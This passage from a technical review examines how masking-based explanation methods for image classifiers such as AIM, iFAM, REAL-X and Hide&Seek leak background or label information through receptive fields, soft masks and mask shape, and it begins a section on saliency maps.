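| First | 56 | 4 | 3 | 4 + 3 × 24 = 76 |
| Second | 28 | 8 | 3 | 76 + 4 + 3 × 48 = 224 |
| Third | 14 | 16 | 9 | 224 + 8 + 9 × 96 = 1,096 |
| Fourth | 7 | 32 | 3 | 1,096 + 16 + 3 × 192 = 1,688 |

The picture is only 224 pixels wide. After the second stage, a position in the middle of the grid can depend on nearly all of it, and a position in the corner on about a quarter, because the rest of the corner's receptive field lies outside the picture. By the third of the nine blocks in the third stage, even a corner position can depend on every pixel. AIM[2] masks only the 14-by-14 and 7-by-7 maps, so every feature it keeps could in principle contain information from anywhere in the picture. AIM[1] also masks the 28-by-28 map, where each position can depend on a smaller but still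 large area.

These widths are upper limits, and most of the influence comes from a smaller area, because pixels near the centre of the field can affect the output along many more paths through the layers than pixels at its edge. In the three convolutions of the first stage, for example, 37 paths along a single row of the grid connect the centre of the field to the output, and only one connects its outermost position. In two dimensions, the centre has 37 × 37, or 1,369, paths and a corner still has one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence therefore falls off from the centre like a bell curve, and that the area with real influence, the effective receptive field, is only a fraction of the theoretical one. *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023) states that the effective width grows with the square root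 of the number of layers, so four times as many layers only double it.

In ConvNeXt-tiny too, *Dilated convolution with learnable spacings* (2021) finds that the central pixels affect the last layer most. *Fast-ParC* (2022) finds that a ConvNeXt's sensitivity also drops with distance from the centre, but that its effective receptive field is larger than that of ResNet-50, which uses 3-by-3 convolutions.

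On a small picture, however, even the effective field is large. *FFNet* (2024) reports its size for ConvNeXt-B, a bigger version of the network, on pictures enlarged to 1,024 pixels per side. The smallest rectangle around the pixels that contributed most to the central position covered 2.2%, 3.7%, 7.9% or 64.6% of the picture, depending on how much of the contribution it had to include. Squares with the same areas would be roughly 150, 200, 290 and 820 pixels wide. ConvNeXt-tiny has fewer layers and probably a somewhat narrower field, but the smallest of these squares would cover 46% of a 224-pixel picture. A feature at the bird's position therefore depends mainly on nearby pixels, which often include many lake pixels.

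Alshami and colleagues do not report a test of whether information from outside the mask reaches the decision in AIM, such as holding the masks fixed while replacing the hidden lake with a forest. In their additional experiments, they cropped pictures so that the birds were off centre, started the mask estimators from different weights, removed the classification errors of the separate stages, and used one mask for all stages instead of a new one at each. The single mask did slightly worse on the 200 bird species, at 88.1% to 88.5% compared with 88.6% to 88.8%. In discussing this result, they remark that feature maps lose spatial localisation as they pass through the network, which is also true of the features that AIM's masks keep.

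The AIM paper's only evidence on hidden regions is indirect. AIM greatly raised ConvNeXt-tiny's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100%, so the background affects the label less than it did. But the remaining errors could arise because the masks kept some water or because information about the water reached the decision through the bird's positions, and accuracy can't distinguish between these causes.

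### The same mask, early or late

Separating the two explanations requires masks that are known to be accurate. In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) trained a segmentation network on the birds' outlines and gave its masks to both kinds of classifier. The masks were accurate: their overlap score for the bird was 96% on ordinary photographs and 92% on pictures with swapped backgrounds. They trained the classifiers to name 200 species from the ordinary photographs, then tested them on the same species pasted onto the Waterbirds backgrounds, a test set they later call Waterbird200.

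| Network, all layers trained | No mask | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, class token and patches | 68.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |
| ViT-B, patches only | 67.7 | 84.5 | 89.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.0 |

ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. In the first row, early masking is 14 points better than late masking with the same masks. On the ordinary photographs the two differ by less than one point (91.4% and 90.7%), so the weakness of late masking appears only when the backgrounds change.

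Part of the 14-point gap comes from the class token, an extra item that a transformer uses to gather information from the whole picture. When the final classifier received only the patch features, late masking improved by almost ten points and the gap shrank to under five. The size of the leak depends heavily on which features the classifier uses, but late masking was worse in every version.

The ConvNeXt results are more relevant to AIM. When Aniraj and colleagues trained only the final layer of ConvNeXt-B, late masking reached 78.0% and early masking 80.1%, compared with 66.0% without a mask. They take this as a sign that the network's features are fairly local. Training the whole network then improved early masking by seven points but late masking by only half a point. The late-masking network may have learned to carry useful background cues into the positions that the mask keeps. Alternatively,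 a network may need training to adapt to blacked-out backgrounds, which would help only early masking. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. AIM also trains its backbone, so the larger gap between early and late masking after full training is the closer comparison.

Moving the mask from after the last stage to after the second-last raised the smaller ConvNeXt-S's accuracy from 77.2% to 81.2%, and masking the image itself raised it to 88.0%. In the large version, the same changes raised accuracy from 79.4% to 79.7% and then to 88.2%, so nearly all the gain came from masking the image.

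In their 2025 paper, Aniraj and colleagues repeat the comparison on the two-class Waterbirds set, using the birds' true outlines as masks. Worst-group accuracy was 97.2% with early masking and 84.0% with late masking. Without any mask, the same type of transformer reached 88.5% when only its last layer was trained and 95.8% when all of it was. Late masking therefore gave no protection from the background, even with an exact outline of the bird. The 95.8% result also shows that Waterbirds is nearly solved for this transformer without masking, so Waterbird200 is the more demanding test.

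Neither paper tests the AIM method of Alshami and colleagues. The 2024 image model by El-Nouby and colleagues is also called AIM, but it is different.

### Closing the leak in a transformer

A transformer represents each patch of the picture as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of all the tokens, a step called attention. The receptive field is therefore the whole picture from the first layer on, and blacking out the hidden patches is not the only way to remove them. Aniraj and colleagues block them inside the attention step:

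$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}} + M\right)V.$$

The entry in row i and column j of QKᵀ scores how relevant token j is to token i, and D is the length of the lists being compared. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights add up to one. V holds the content to be mixed. M's entry for each pair of tokens is minus infinity if the mask hides either token and zero otherwise.

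Suppose the scores for a token on the mallard's wing are 1 for itself, 0 for the head and 3 for the lake. Without M, the weights are 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84, so most of the information the wing token receives comes from the lake. M adds minus infinity to the lake's score, which makes its weight exactly zero because e to the power of minus infinity is zero. The other two weights become 0.73 and 0.27. The same M applies in every layer, so information from the lake can't enter later either. Using a large negative number instead of minus infinity would leave the lake with a tiny weight, and a soft mask leaves it with a larger one.

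iFAM, the model that Aniraj and colleagues build around this, has two stages. The first is PDiscoFormer, an existing late-masking method that divides the picture into a chosen number of parts and a background, using only the image labels and some assumptions about what parts look like. iFAM merges the parts into one hard mask. A second transformer then starts again from the original picture, with all other patches blocked. The straight-through method, which AIM's relatives use for the same purpose, allows the second stage's classification error to train the first.

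The table compares the full model with three altered versions, all with four parts. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs in which the training dogs are mostly outdoors and the test dogs indoors.

| Version | Ordinary bird photographs | Waterbird200 | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full iFAM | 90.1 | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| No second stage | 89.1 | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| Soft masks | 90.6 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
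| Second stage's transformer not trained | 89.1 | 83.7 | 85.0 |

Without the second stage, iFAM is the late-masking method, and its score falls by 10 points on Waterbird200 and 13 on MetaShift. Extra training explains little of this drop, since a second stage whose backbone is left at its general-purpose weights keeps most of the gain. Using soft masks lowers the scores by 0.4 and 2.3 points, respectively. Aniraj and colleagues call this effect significant, though it is tiny on Waterbird200. In this model, then, where the mask acts matters far more than whether it is perfectly hard.

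iFAM was also tested on the ImageNet-9 backgrounds challenge, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds. In one version the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other it comes from a picture of a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures how much a model relies on backgrounds. The drop was 6.0 points for the unmasked transformer, 5.3 for PDiscoFormer (93.9% to 88.6%), which masks late, and 2.4 for iFAM, which masks early. Late masking thus reduced the reliance on backgrounds only slightly, while early masking reduced it by more than half.

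Chest X-rays for a collapsed lung show the same pattern. Many patients with the condition already have a drainage tube in the chest, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. On cases without a tube, PDiscoFormer scored 46.7 and iFAM scored 65.9, where guessing gives 50. A classifier trained with hand-drawn boxes around the relevant area scored 72.0.

iFAM's remaining dependence on backgrounds is not a leak through the mask. Its masks on Waterbird200 overlap the true bird by 64% to 70%, measured as shared area divided by combined area, because the first stage sometimes takes objects in the new background for parts of a bird. Early masking ensures that the predictor uses nothing but the visible patches. It does not ensure that those patches show the bird, though a viewer can at least check this in the mask.

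### Leakage between parts of one object

Information can also leak from other parts of the object. Some classifiers give part-level explanations, such as "this is a gull because of its beak", which can mislead if the features at the beak describe the whole bird. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this leakage by trying to predict an attribute of one part from the features of another. If features from the mouth region reveal that someone is wearing a hat, they contain information from outside that region.

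For each part, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict all attributes from that part's features alone. Part specificity is the accuracy with the right part minus the accuracy with the wrong ones:

$$\text{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k \in K_g^+} \text{mAP}_g^k \;-\; \frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k \in K_g^-} \text{mAP}_g^k.$$

Here g is a body part such as the head, K⁺ contains the image regions that match it, and K⁻ contains the rest. Mean average precision (mAP) measures, from 0 to 1, how well a classifier ranks pictures that have an attribute above those that lack it. The final score is the average over all body parts.

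A low score doesn't prove leakage, because the parts can be related in reality. A bird with a black head often has black wings, so even a description based only on the wings would help to predict the colour of the head. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compute the score twice for each network, once with late masking and once with each part processed in isolation. Relations between the parts are present both times, so they cannot explain the difference between the two scores.

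On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the widely used pretrained transformer DINOv3 scored 0.036 with late masking and 0.266 with early masking. With late masking, the wrong part of the face was almost as informative as the right one. On birds, the scores were 0.019 and 0.070. The early score is lower than on CelebA, probably because the colours of a bird's parts are more correlated than hats and smiles are. All the networks that could be tested both ways showed the same pattern, including two designed to keep features local. The two settings also summarise a part differently, since late masking averages patch features and early masking uses a separate class token. That could affect the size of the gap, but it hardly explains the sevenfold difference on CelebA.

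Chest X-rays were evaluated with a different measure because a disease can appear in different places. For each finding, the image part whose features predicted it most strongly was compared with the area radiologists had outlined, to see if the two overlapped. RAD-DINO, a transformer pretrained on chest X-rays, scored 0.53 with late masking and 0.62 with early masking. Even a single pixel of overlap counts, so with late masking the most predictive part did not touch the outlined area in nearly half of the cases.

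The improvement was uneven. The score rose from 0.40 to 0.90 for a collapsed lung but fell from 0.43 to 0.36 for lung lesions. Both changes rest on very few scans. Every score for a collapsed lung is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests about ten patients, and the fall for lung lesions would be one scan out of fourteen. The average is more reliable than the score for any one condition, but it rose by only nine points, and more than a third of the cases still fail.

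### Soft masks and noise

Soft masks did far more harm in this X-ray work than in iFAM. Aniraj and colleagues compared three versions of a two-stage model with a single-stage model that scored 0.58 on the same overlap measure. The straight-through version scored 0.76, the soft version 0.28, and the purely hard version 0.56. They attribute the soft version's failure to signals that cross the borders between parts during training. But the straight-through version also uses soft values to compute its training corrections, and differs in using hard masks to predict. The harm must therefore come from what passes through the soft mask at prediction time and what the model learns to do with it. Blocking this leak is not sufficient, since the purely hard version still scored slightly below the single-stage model. Its training signal can shrink a part but not enlarge it, so the parts may stay too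 small.

In SANM, averaging over neighbouring pixels can recover a dimmed picture from the noise, even at a mask value of 0.1. Averaging over a block of 32 by 32 pixels shrinks the noise to about 0.03 of the picture's spread of values, while a large uniform area such as a lake stays at a tenth of its original strength. The block's average colour would then stand out clearly.

Even pixels with a mask value of exactly 0 reveal a little about the hidden part of the picture, because Formby and colleagues match the noise that replaces them to the mean and spread of the whole picture. When about half of a 224-by-224 picture is replaced, the predictor receives some 25,000 noise samples, enough to estimate the mean with an error of less than 1% of the picture's spread.

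The hidden region's statistics can then be calculated from those of the visible region and the whole picture. For example, if the noise shows that the picture's average level of blue is 0.6, and the visible half has an average of 0.4, the hidden half must have an average of 0.8. If SANM computes the statistics separately for each colour, this could be enough to distinguish many lakes from forests. If it uses one mean for all colours, only the overall brightness and contrast leak. Either way, only a few numbers leak, and Formby and colleagues do not test whether the predictor uses them. Taking the mean and spread from the whole training set would remove this leak, but the fill would match each picture less well. Their "direct guarantee" about what the classifier receives holds for the details of a fully hidden region, but not for its average.

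### The price of early masking, and why the selector needs context

Early masking requires a second pass through a network because the mask has to exist before the predictor can start. Aniraj and colleagues estimate that iFAM needs 22.8 billion operations per picture instead of 17.5 billion, provided that the mask keeps 30% of the patches and the second stage skips the rest. Keeping the parts of an object separate adds more overhead. The 2026 model processes 143 pictures per second, compared with 310 for the single-stage version.

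Predicting only from isolated parts can also reduce accuracy. When Aniraj and colleagues predicted attributes this way, the score fell from 72.0 to 63.5 on CelebA and from 87.6 to 81.0 on chest X-rays, though it barely changed on birds (34.7 to 34.2). They say the lost accuracy had come from unfaithful shortcuts. Some of it may have, but context can also be good evidence. A doctor judges whether a heart is enlarged by comparing it with the width of the chest, and a model that receives only the heart cannot make that comparison.

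Adding the predictions of both stages raised the scores to 73.9 on CelebA and 88.4 on X-rays, higher than the single-stage model. Aniraj and colleagues present this as having both accuracy and a guarantee that the diagnosis is based on the right anatomy. But the guarantee covers only the second stage. The first stage's features contain information from the whole picture, so adding its prediction means the combined answer can again depend on anything in the X-ray.

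The selector also needs access to hidden regions, because finding an object often requires its surroundings. A brown patch may be a duck's back or a piece of driftwood, and a selector that received only the patch could not determine whether to keep it. Alshami and colleagues tried masking each stage before the next one, but the masks ended up almost fully open, which suggests that selecting regions before the network has processed the whole picture is hard in practice. iFAM therefore gives its selector the whole image and restricts only the predictor. Information from the lake cannot enter the predictor's features for the mallard, but it can still influence which patches the selector keeps.

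## Can the shape of the mask carry the answer?

Because iFAM's selector processes the whole picture, it could classify the picture itself and pass the label on through its choice of patches. Suppose it keeps a patch of sky on the left for waterbirds and one on the right for landbirds. Even if the two patches look identical, the predictor can learn that a patch on the left means a waterbird. Researchers call this encoding, because the positions of the kept patches carry the label, rather than their content. A viewer who sees the mask on the sky might conclude that the classifier relies on the sky.

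### Why training can reward a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that such a code can be the best possible solution to a common training objective. They studied methods that train a selector and a predictor together, in particular L2X and INVASE, which date from 2018 and 2019. These methods maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y \sim F}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_{\text{sel}}(s \mid x)}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\big].$$

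Here F is the source of the pictures x and their labels y, and s is a hard mask that the selector draws after processing x. The masking function m(x, s) replaces every hidden position with a fixed value. The first term rewards the predictor for giving the right label a high probability, and the penalty R(s) grows with the number of kept positions. L2X has no penalty and instead fixes the number of kept positions in advance.

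The objective rewards any masked picture that helps the predictor, for whatever reason. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the picture fully determines the label and there are at least as many positions as classes, the objective's best solution keeps at most one position per picture.

The proof counts masks. With D positions, the number of different masks that keep at most j of them is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{D}{i},$$

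and a code needs at least one mask per class. If there are no more classes than positions, j = 1 is enough, since there are already D masks with a single position. The selector classifies the picture and keeps the position assigned to that class, and the predictor looks up which class the position stands for. Its predictions are perfect, so keeping more positions can't improve them and only adds to the penalty. If the picture leaves some doubt about the label, a mask can stand for a list of probabilities instead, such as 70% gull and 30% tern.

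The lemma describes the optimum, which real training may never reach. It also does not apply directly to AIM, whose penalty pushes each mask towards a target size and so does not reward shrinking it to one position. But AIM's loss does not discourage a code that uses a quarter of the grid, and SANM's target distribution does not discourage codes either.

### One pixel, 96% accuracy

Jethani and colleagues tested these methods on MNIST, which contains 70,000 handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels each. For each method, they chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the 97.8% accuracy of a network that received the whole image. L2X reached 96.0% with one pixel. A black or white pixel at a fixed position can divide the digits into at most two groups, so nearly all of this accuracy must have come from the pixel's position.

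To separate content from position, Jethani and colleagues trained another predictor, EVAL-X, on random masks that keep each pixel with a probability of one half, regardless of the picture. Because these masks carry no information about the digit, EVAL-X can learn only from the content of the visible pixels. They then gave EVAL-X the pixels that each method had selected.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
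|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

REAL-X, the method the paper proposes, trains the predictor separately from the mask selector. BASE-X is a control that otherwise follows REAL-X's training procedure but trains the two together. With L2X's masks, EVAL-X's accuracy was little better than the roughly 10% expected from guessing. BASE-X encoded the digits 1 and 7 by selecting a few pixels or none at all.

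The low scores may overstate the problem somewhat, because EVAL-X had practically no training on very sparse masks. Its training masks kept each of 784 pixels with a probability of one half, and such masks almost always keep between 350 and 434 pixels. This may have affected INVASE's score. Jethani and colleagues observe that INVASE kept mostly the same pixels for every digit, and a mask that never changes cannot encode anything. Its drop of 43 points must therefore come from small differences between its masks, from EVAL-X's difficulty with sparse masks, or from both. The conclusion is safer for L2X, since one pixel's content could not have produced 96%.

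They also trained the methods to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, using 5,600 scans of which about half showed the condition. With their own predictors, L2X reached 75.0% and BASE-X 74.3%, compared with 78.0% for a network given the whole scan. With EVAL-X, L2X fell to 54.0%, INVASE to 52.3% and BASE-X to 51.7%. The test set had only 300 scans, so none of these scores is clearly better than chance. REAL-X did better than all three.

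Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 of the scans by whether the selected pixels were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. REAL-X tended to select the margins of the heart, which a doctor needs to judge its width. The rankings measure plausibility, because the radiologists judged what a doctor could conclude from the pixels. But they suggest that a person can sometimes notice a code, at least when the selected pixels make no medical sense.

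### How much a mask could carry

A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits of information. Choosing one of 784 pixels can therefore convey 9.6 bits, while naming one of ten digits takes 3.3. An AIM mask that keeps 12 cells of a 7-by-7 grid has about 92 billion possible forms, or 36 bits, while naming one of 200 bird species takes 7.6. Even two cells would be enough for 200 species, since there are 1,176 ways to choose two cells out of 49.

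A mask can encode the class and still look normal, because nearly all of it can lie on the object. In Waterbirds, for example, a mask could place 11 of its 12 cells on the bird and use the twelfth to signal the class, on the left for "waterbird" and on the right for "landbird".

These figures show how much information a mask could carry, but not whether any trained model uses it. If the visible content is enough to name the bird, the predictor gains little from a code, and the content may be easier to use for a network that has already learned to recognise objects. The predictor must also be able to read the code. If it only averages the kept feature vectors, as in the late-masking formula, it doesn't receive their positions. The selector could still influence the average by choosing which vectors to include, such as one from the lake.

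*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) found a different problem in models that pick a patch from a mosaic and classify it. Some models were accurate despite picking the wrong patch, and in most of these cases their attention was spread over several patches. Sparser attention makes this less likely, but it does not prevent encoding, since L2X can encode the answer in the position of a single pixel.

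### The feature that decides where to look

A mask can also mislead when everything it shows is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A heart scan may be most informative if the patient's blood level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can check the troponin level and show only the appropriate scan. The predictor can then infer the troponin level from the type of scan, so the explanation leaves out a measurement that affected every prediction.

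One test of this uses artificial data in which each case is eleven random numbers, x₁ to x₁₁. In one dataset, the label depends on x₁ and x₂ if x₁₁ is negative, and on x₃ to x₆ otherwise. A correct explanation must therefore always include x₁₁. But a second lemma shows that the joint objective favours leaving it out, because the choice between the two groups already reveals the sign of x₁₁ and each additional number adds a penalty.

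Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) repeated the test in *Hide&Seek* and added their own method of the same name. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method selected x₁₁.

| Method | 2021 results, three datasets | 2026 results, median |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3, 31.2, 61.5 | about 58 |
| INVASE | 41.1, 47.2, 37.6 | about 51 |
| BASE-X | 35.0, 24.5, 27.2 | not tested |
| REAL-X | 100, 100, 100 | 100 |
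| Hide&Seek | did not exist | 100 |

The lemma predicts that the joint methods never select x₁₁. Jethani and colleagues attribute the higher rates to incomplete training in INVASE and, in L2X, to a fixed number of selections that leaves room for x₁₁. Ellinson and colleagues explain rates near 50% more specifically. If the selector omits x₁₁ only when it is positive, the predictor can learn to treat a missing x₁₁ as positive. Since x₁₁ is positive half the time, the selector then omits it in half of the cases without any loss of accuracy. Adding x₁₁ back by hand raised the share of relevant numbers that INVASE found from 83–90% to over 99%, so x₁₁ accounted for almost all the relevant numbers it had missed.

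Accuracy does not reveal the omission. In the first 2021 dataset, INVASE left out x₁₁ more than half the time but still predicted 71.3% of labels correctly, compared with 70.1% for REAL-X.

Early masking does not prevent this failure. Suppose a selector keeps the bill when the background is water and the feet when it is land, and the predictor outputs "waterbird" more readily for a bill than for feet. Moving the same bird from a lake to a forest could then change the predicted label, even though every visible patch shows the bird and no water enters the predictor's features. The same can happen with any selector that processes the full image.

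### Maps made for a chosen class

Information about the label can also enter an explanation through the choice of class to explain. Grad-CAM and many other saliency methods produce a separate heatmap for each class, such as one for "waterbird" and another for "landbird". In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call these methods class-dependent. They prove that if the chosen class is the true label, the highlighted features can predict it better, on average, than the complete input does. The extra accuracy comes from the label used to make the map, an effect they call label leakage.

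A mask can carry the answer by leaving out evidence for other classes. In one example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain", and the full note implies a 55% chance of the patient returning to hospital. If the explanation omits "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

Using the model's predicted class instead of the true label removes the advantage on average, because the prediction contains no information beyond the input. An individual explanation can still make the predicted class look more certain than it is. AIM and SANM avoid label leakage in this strict sense because they do not give their selectors the true label. However, a selector that predicts the label can still mask out evidence against its prediction.

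### Testing for encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition that covers both the pixel code and the missing troponin level. Let v be a set of positions, x_v the content at those positions, and E_v a variable that is 1 when the selector keeps exactly v and 0 otherwise. The mask encodes if, for some masks that actually occur,

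$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a.$$

In words, the label y still depends on whether the selector chose v, even when the content a at those positions is known. For example, half of all pictures with the same plain blue patch in the top left corner might show waterbirds. If the selector keeps only this patch in some of these pictures, and nine out of ten of those show waterbirds, its choice gives information about the label that the patch itself does not contain.

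If a mask does not encode, its visible content alone predicts the label as well as the content and the choice of positions do together. Puli and colleagues call this "what you see is what you get", and Alshami and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for AIM. The definition is strict enough that a mask tracing a bird's outline exactly may count as encoding, because its edge gives information about the bird's shape that the visible pixels alone might not.

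When masks have to be small, EVAL-X can give a higher score to a mask that encodes, under this definition, than to one that does not. Puli and colleagues prove that the masks with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encode, but a small mask may be unable to reach that score.

They demonstrated this with pictures made of four patches. The top left patch is blue or red. If it is blue, the label is the animal in the top right patch, a cat or a dog, and if it is red, the label is the animal in the bottom right patch. Their own score, STRIPE-X, starts from EVAL-X and subtracts a penalty for encoding:

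$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\big].$$

I is the mutual information, which measures how much the choice of v reveals about the label once the visible content is known. The experiments set the weight α to 20. Both scores are average log probabilities, so values closer to zero are better, and guessing gives −0.69.

| What the mask shows | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
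|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that determines the label | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right patch | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that determines the label | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks the mask that hides the colour above the one that always shows the same patch, and STRIPE-X ranks them the other way round. When Puli and colleagues trained REAL-X to keep a single patch, it left out the colour in every picture. REAL-X had always selected x₁₁ in the earlier tests, but in those tests it could keep as many numbers as necessary. With only one patch, it could not show the colour without hiding the animal.

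*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows another way to get a high EVAL-X score. The method explains a model's verdicts on film reviews by picking words typical of whichever verdict the model gave, without examining how the model reached it. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, above the paper's cutoff for detecting encoding, even though nothing connects the words to the model's reasons. An image selector could do the same by choosing patches that look typical of the label it has already guessed.

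STRIPE-X is harder to fool in theory, but it requires estimating how likely the selector is to choose each exact mask. This is manageable with four patches, but with 92 billion possible masks on a 7-by-7 grid, hardly any mask would occur twice, and the estimate would depend heavily on the model used to make it.

### Preventing a code

REAL-X is designed to prevent encoding during training. Its predictor learns only from random masks, as EVAL-X does, and the selector then learns to choose a few positions from which this predictor can give the right label. Since the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, it cannot learn to infer the label from their shape.

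The drawback is that the predictor must cope with any possible combination of visible positions. Ellinson and colleagues point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. They also found that REAL-X's predictions worsened quickly as its masks became sparser, probably because it had trained with about half of the features visible. In the 2021 experiment with x₁₁, 10.7% of the numbers that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. REAL-X also took 76 seconds to train and run on the artificial data, whereas Hide&Seek took five.

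Hide&Seek trains both parts together and uses SANM's formula, but instead of noise it takes each replacement value from the same feature in a randomly chosen training example. A hidden x₁₁ then looks like an ordinary x₁₁, so the predictor can't easily detect that it is missing. Ellinson and colleagues also tested this with correlated features, where implausible combinations could reveal the replacements, and Hide&Seek still selected x₁₁ in at least 99.4% of cases. Correlated data did cause other errors. On real credit card records with artificial labels, 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant in the three tasks with a feature like x₁₁.

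They also argue that leakage would be impossible with a hard mask and replacement values that fit the visible ones perfectly. Their proof treats the set of visible positions as fixed, but a selector chooses it after processing the picture, so the choice can leak the label. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be light or dark, whatever the label. For a waterbird, the selector keeps the pixel if it is light and replaces it at random if it is dark. For a landbird, it keeps dark pixels and replaces light ones. The predictor then receives a light pixel for 75% of waterbirds but only 25% of landbirds. With 25 such pixels, a majority vote would give the right label over 99% of the time, even though every replacement value was perfectly realistic. Hide&Seek's results suggest that training did not produce this kind of leak on the artificial data, but the proof does not rule it out.

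Photographs are also harder to handle than tables of numbers. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so pixels drawn independently from other pictures would stand out and reveal the mask's exact location to the predictor. Filling the gaps realistically would require a second model to generate the missing part. Hide&Seek's only test on images used handwritten 3s and 8s, and Ellinson and colleagues judged the results by whether the highlighted patches looked sensible. SANM's noise is just as easy to recognise as independently drawn pixels, so its predictor can detect the mask's shape.

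Another approach is to restrict the shapes a mask can take. A mask limited to a single round spot has far fewer possible forms than one that can keep any set of cells. But if the spot can be centred on any of 49 cells, its position can still carry 5.6 bits, enough to identify one of ten classes. Restricting the mask until it couldn't encode even two classes would leave the selector almost no choice of which cells to keep, and a fixed shape may fit a heron badly.

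iFAM uses a looser restriction. Extra terms in its training loss, called part-shaping losses, favour coherent parts that recur across pictures. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, another version of the iFAM paper, compare the full model with one that lacks these losses. Worst-group accuracy on MetaShift fell from 88.6% to 79.1%, and accuracy on Waterbird200 fell from 86.1% to 80.2%. On ordinary bird photographs the two were almost equal, at 90.1% with the losses and 90.3% without them.

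Aniraj and colleagues take this as direct evidence for the value of part-shaping, but it is only indirect evidence that the mask's shape encodes the label. The comparison also reduces the number of parts from four to one, so the part-shaping losses may not explain the whole difference. And a selector without those losses could do badly on new backgrounds because it keeps the sofa along with the cat, a visible mistake that requires no encoding. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring how well the content of the kept patches predicts the label without the information in their positions.

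The published evaluations of AIM and SANM do not show whether either model encodes the label in the shape of its mask. Alshami and colleagues evaluate AIM by its accuracy and by how much of a heatmap falls on the labelled object, and a code that uses one cell out of twelve could do well on both. Formby and colleagues list five main experiments on SANM, covering visual comparison, accuracy, the effect of adding and deleting pixels, robustness, and the contribution of each loss term. None of them tests for encoding. SANM has one partial safeguard, since its predictor must also classify the full picture, where no mask can signal the label. The predictor therefore has to learn to use content, though it may also use the mask's shape when there is one.

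An EVAL-X test of AIM would need random masks about as sparse as AIM's own. If each cell of a 7-by-7 grid has an even chance of being kept, only about one mask in 4,000 keeps 12 cells or fewer, so a predictor trained in the usual way would be given almost no masks that sparse.

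## What are the known limits of saliency maps?

A saliency map computed after training cannot pass a code to the classifier, because the classifier never receives the map. For the same reason, training does not push the map to match what the classifier does. How well the two match depends on the formula used to compute the map, and the common formulas measure different things.

### Gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and attention

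Let S(x) be the network's score for one class, such as "waterbird", on the picture x. The simplest saliency map is the plain gradient,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score would change if that value rose very slightly. Larger changes can have quite different effects. For example, suppose the score is min(w, 1), where w is the amount of water, so it stops rising once w reaches 1. At w = 3 the gradient is zero, but removing all the water would lower the score from 1 to 0.

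Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a baseline picture x̄, typically black, and fading it into the photograph:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 E_{\text{grad}}(x_t)\,dt, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x.$$

Here x_t is the mixed picture when a share t of the fade is complete. The method averages the plain gradients along this path and multiplies the average by each pixel's difference from the baseline. In the water example, with a baseline of w = 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards. The average is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 gives the water its full contribution of 1. Over the whole picture, integrated gradients add up to S(x) − S(x̄), the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline. This property is called completeness. The choice of baseline matters a good deal. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero,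 so the map can't highlight a cormorant's black plumage however much the classifier relies on it.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional feature map instead of the pixels. If Aᵏ is the grid of values for pattern k, and Z is the number of positions in it, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{CAM}}(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

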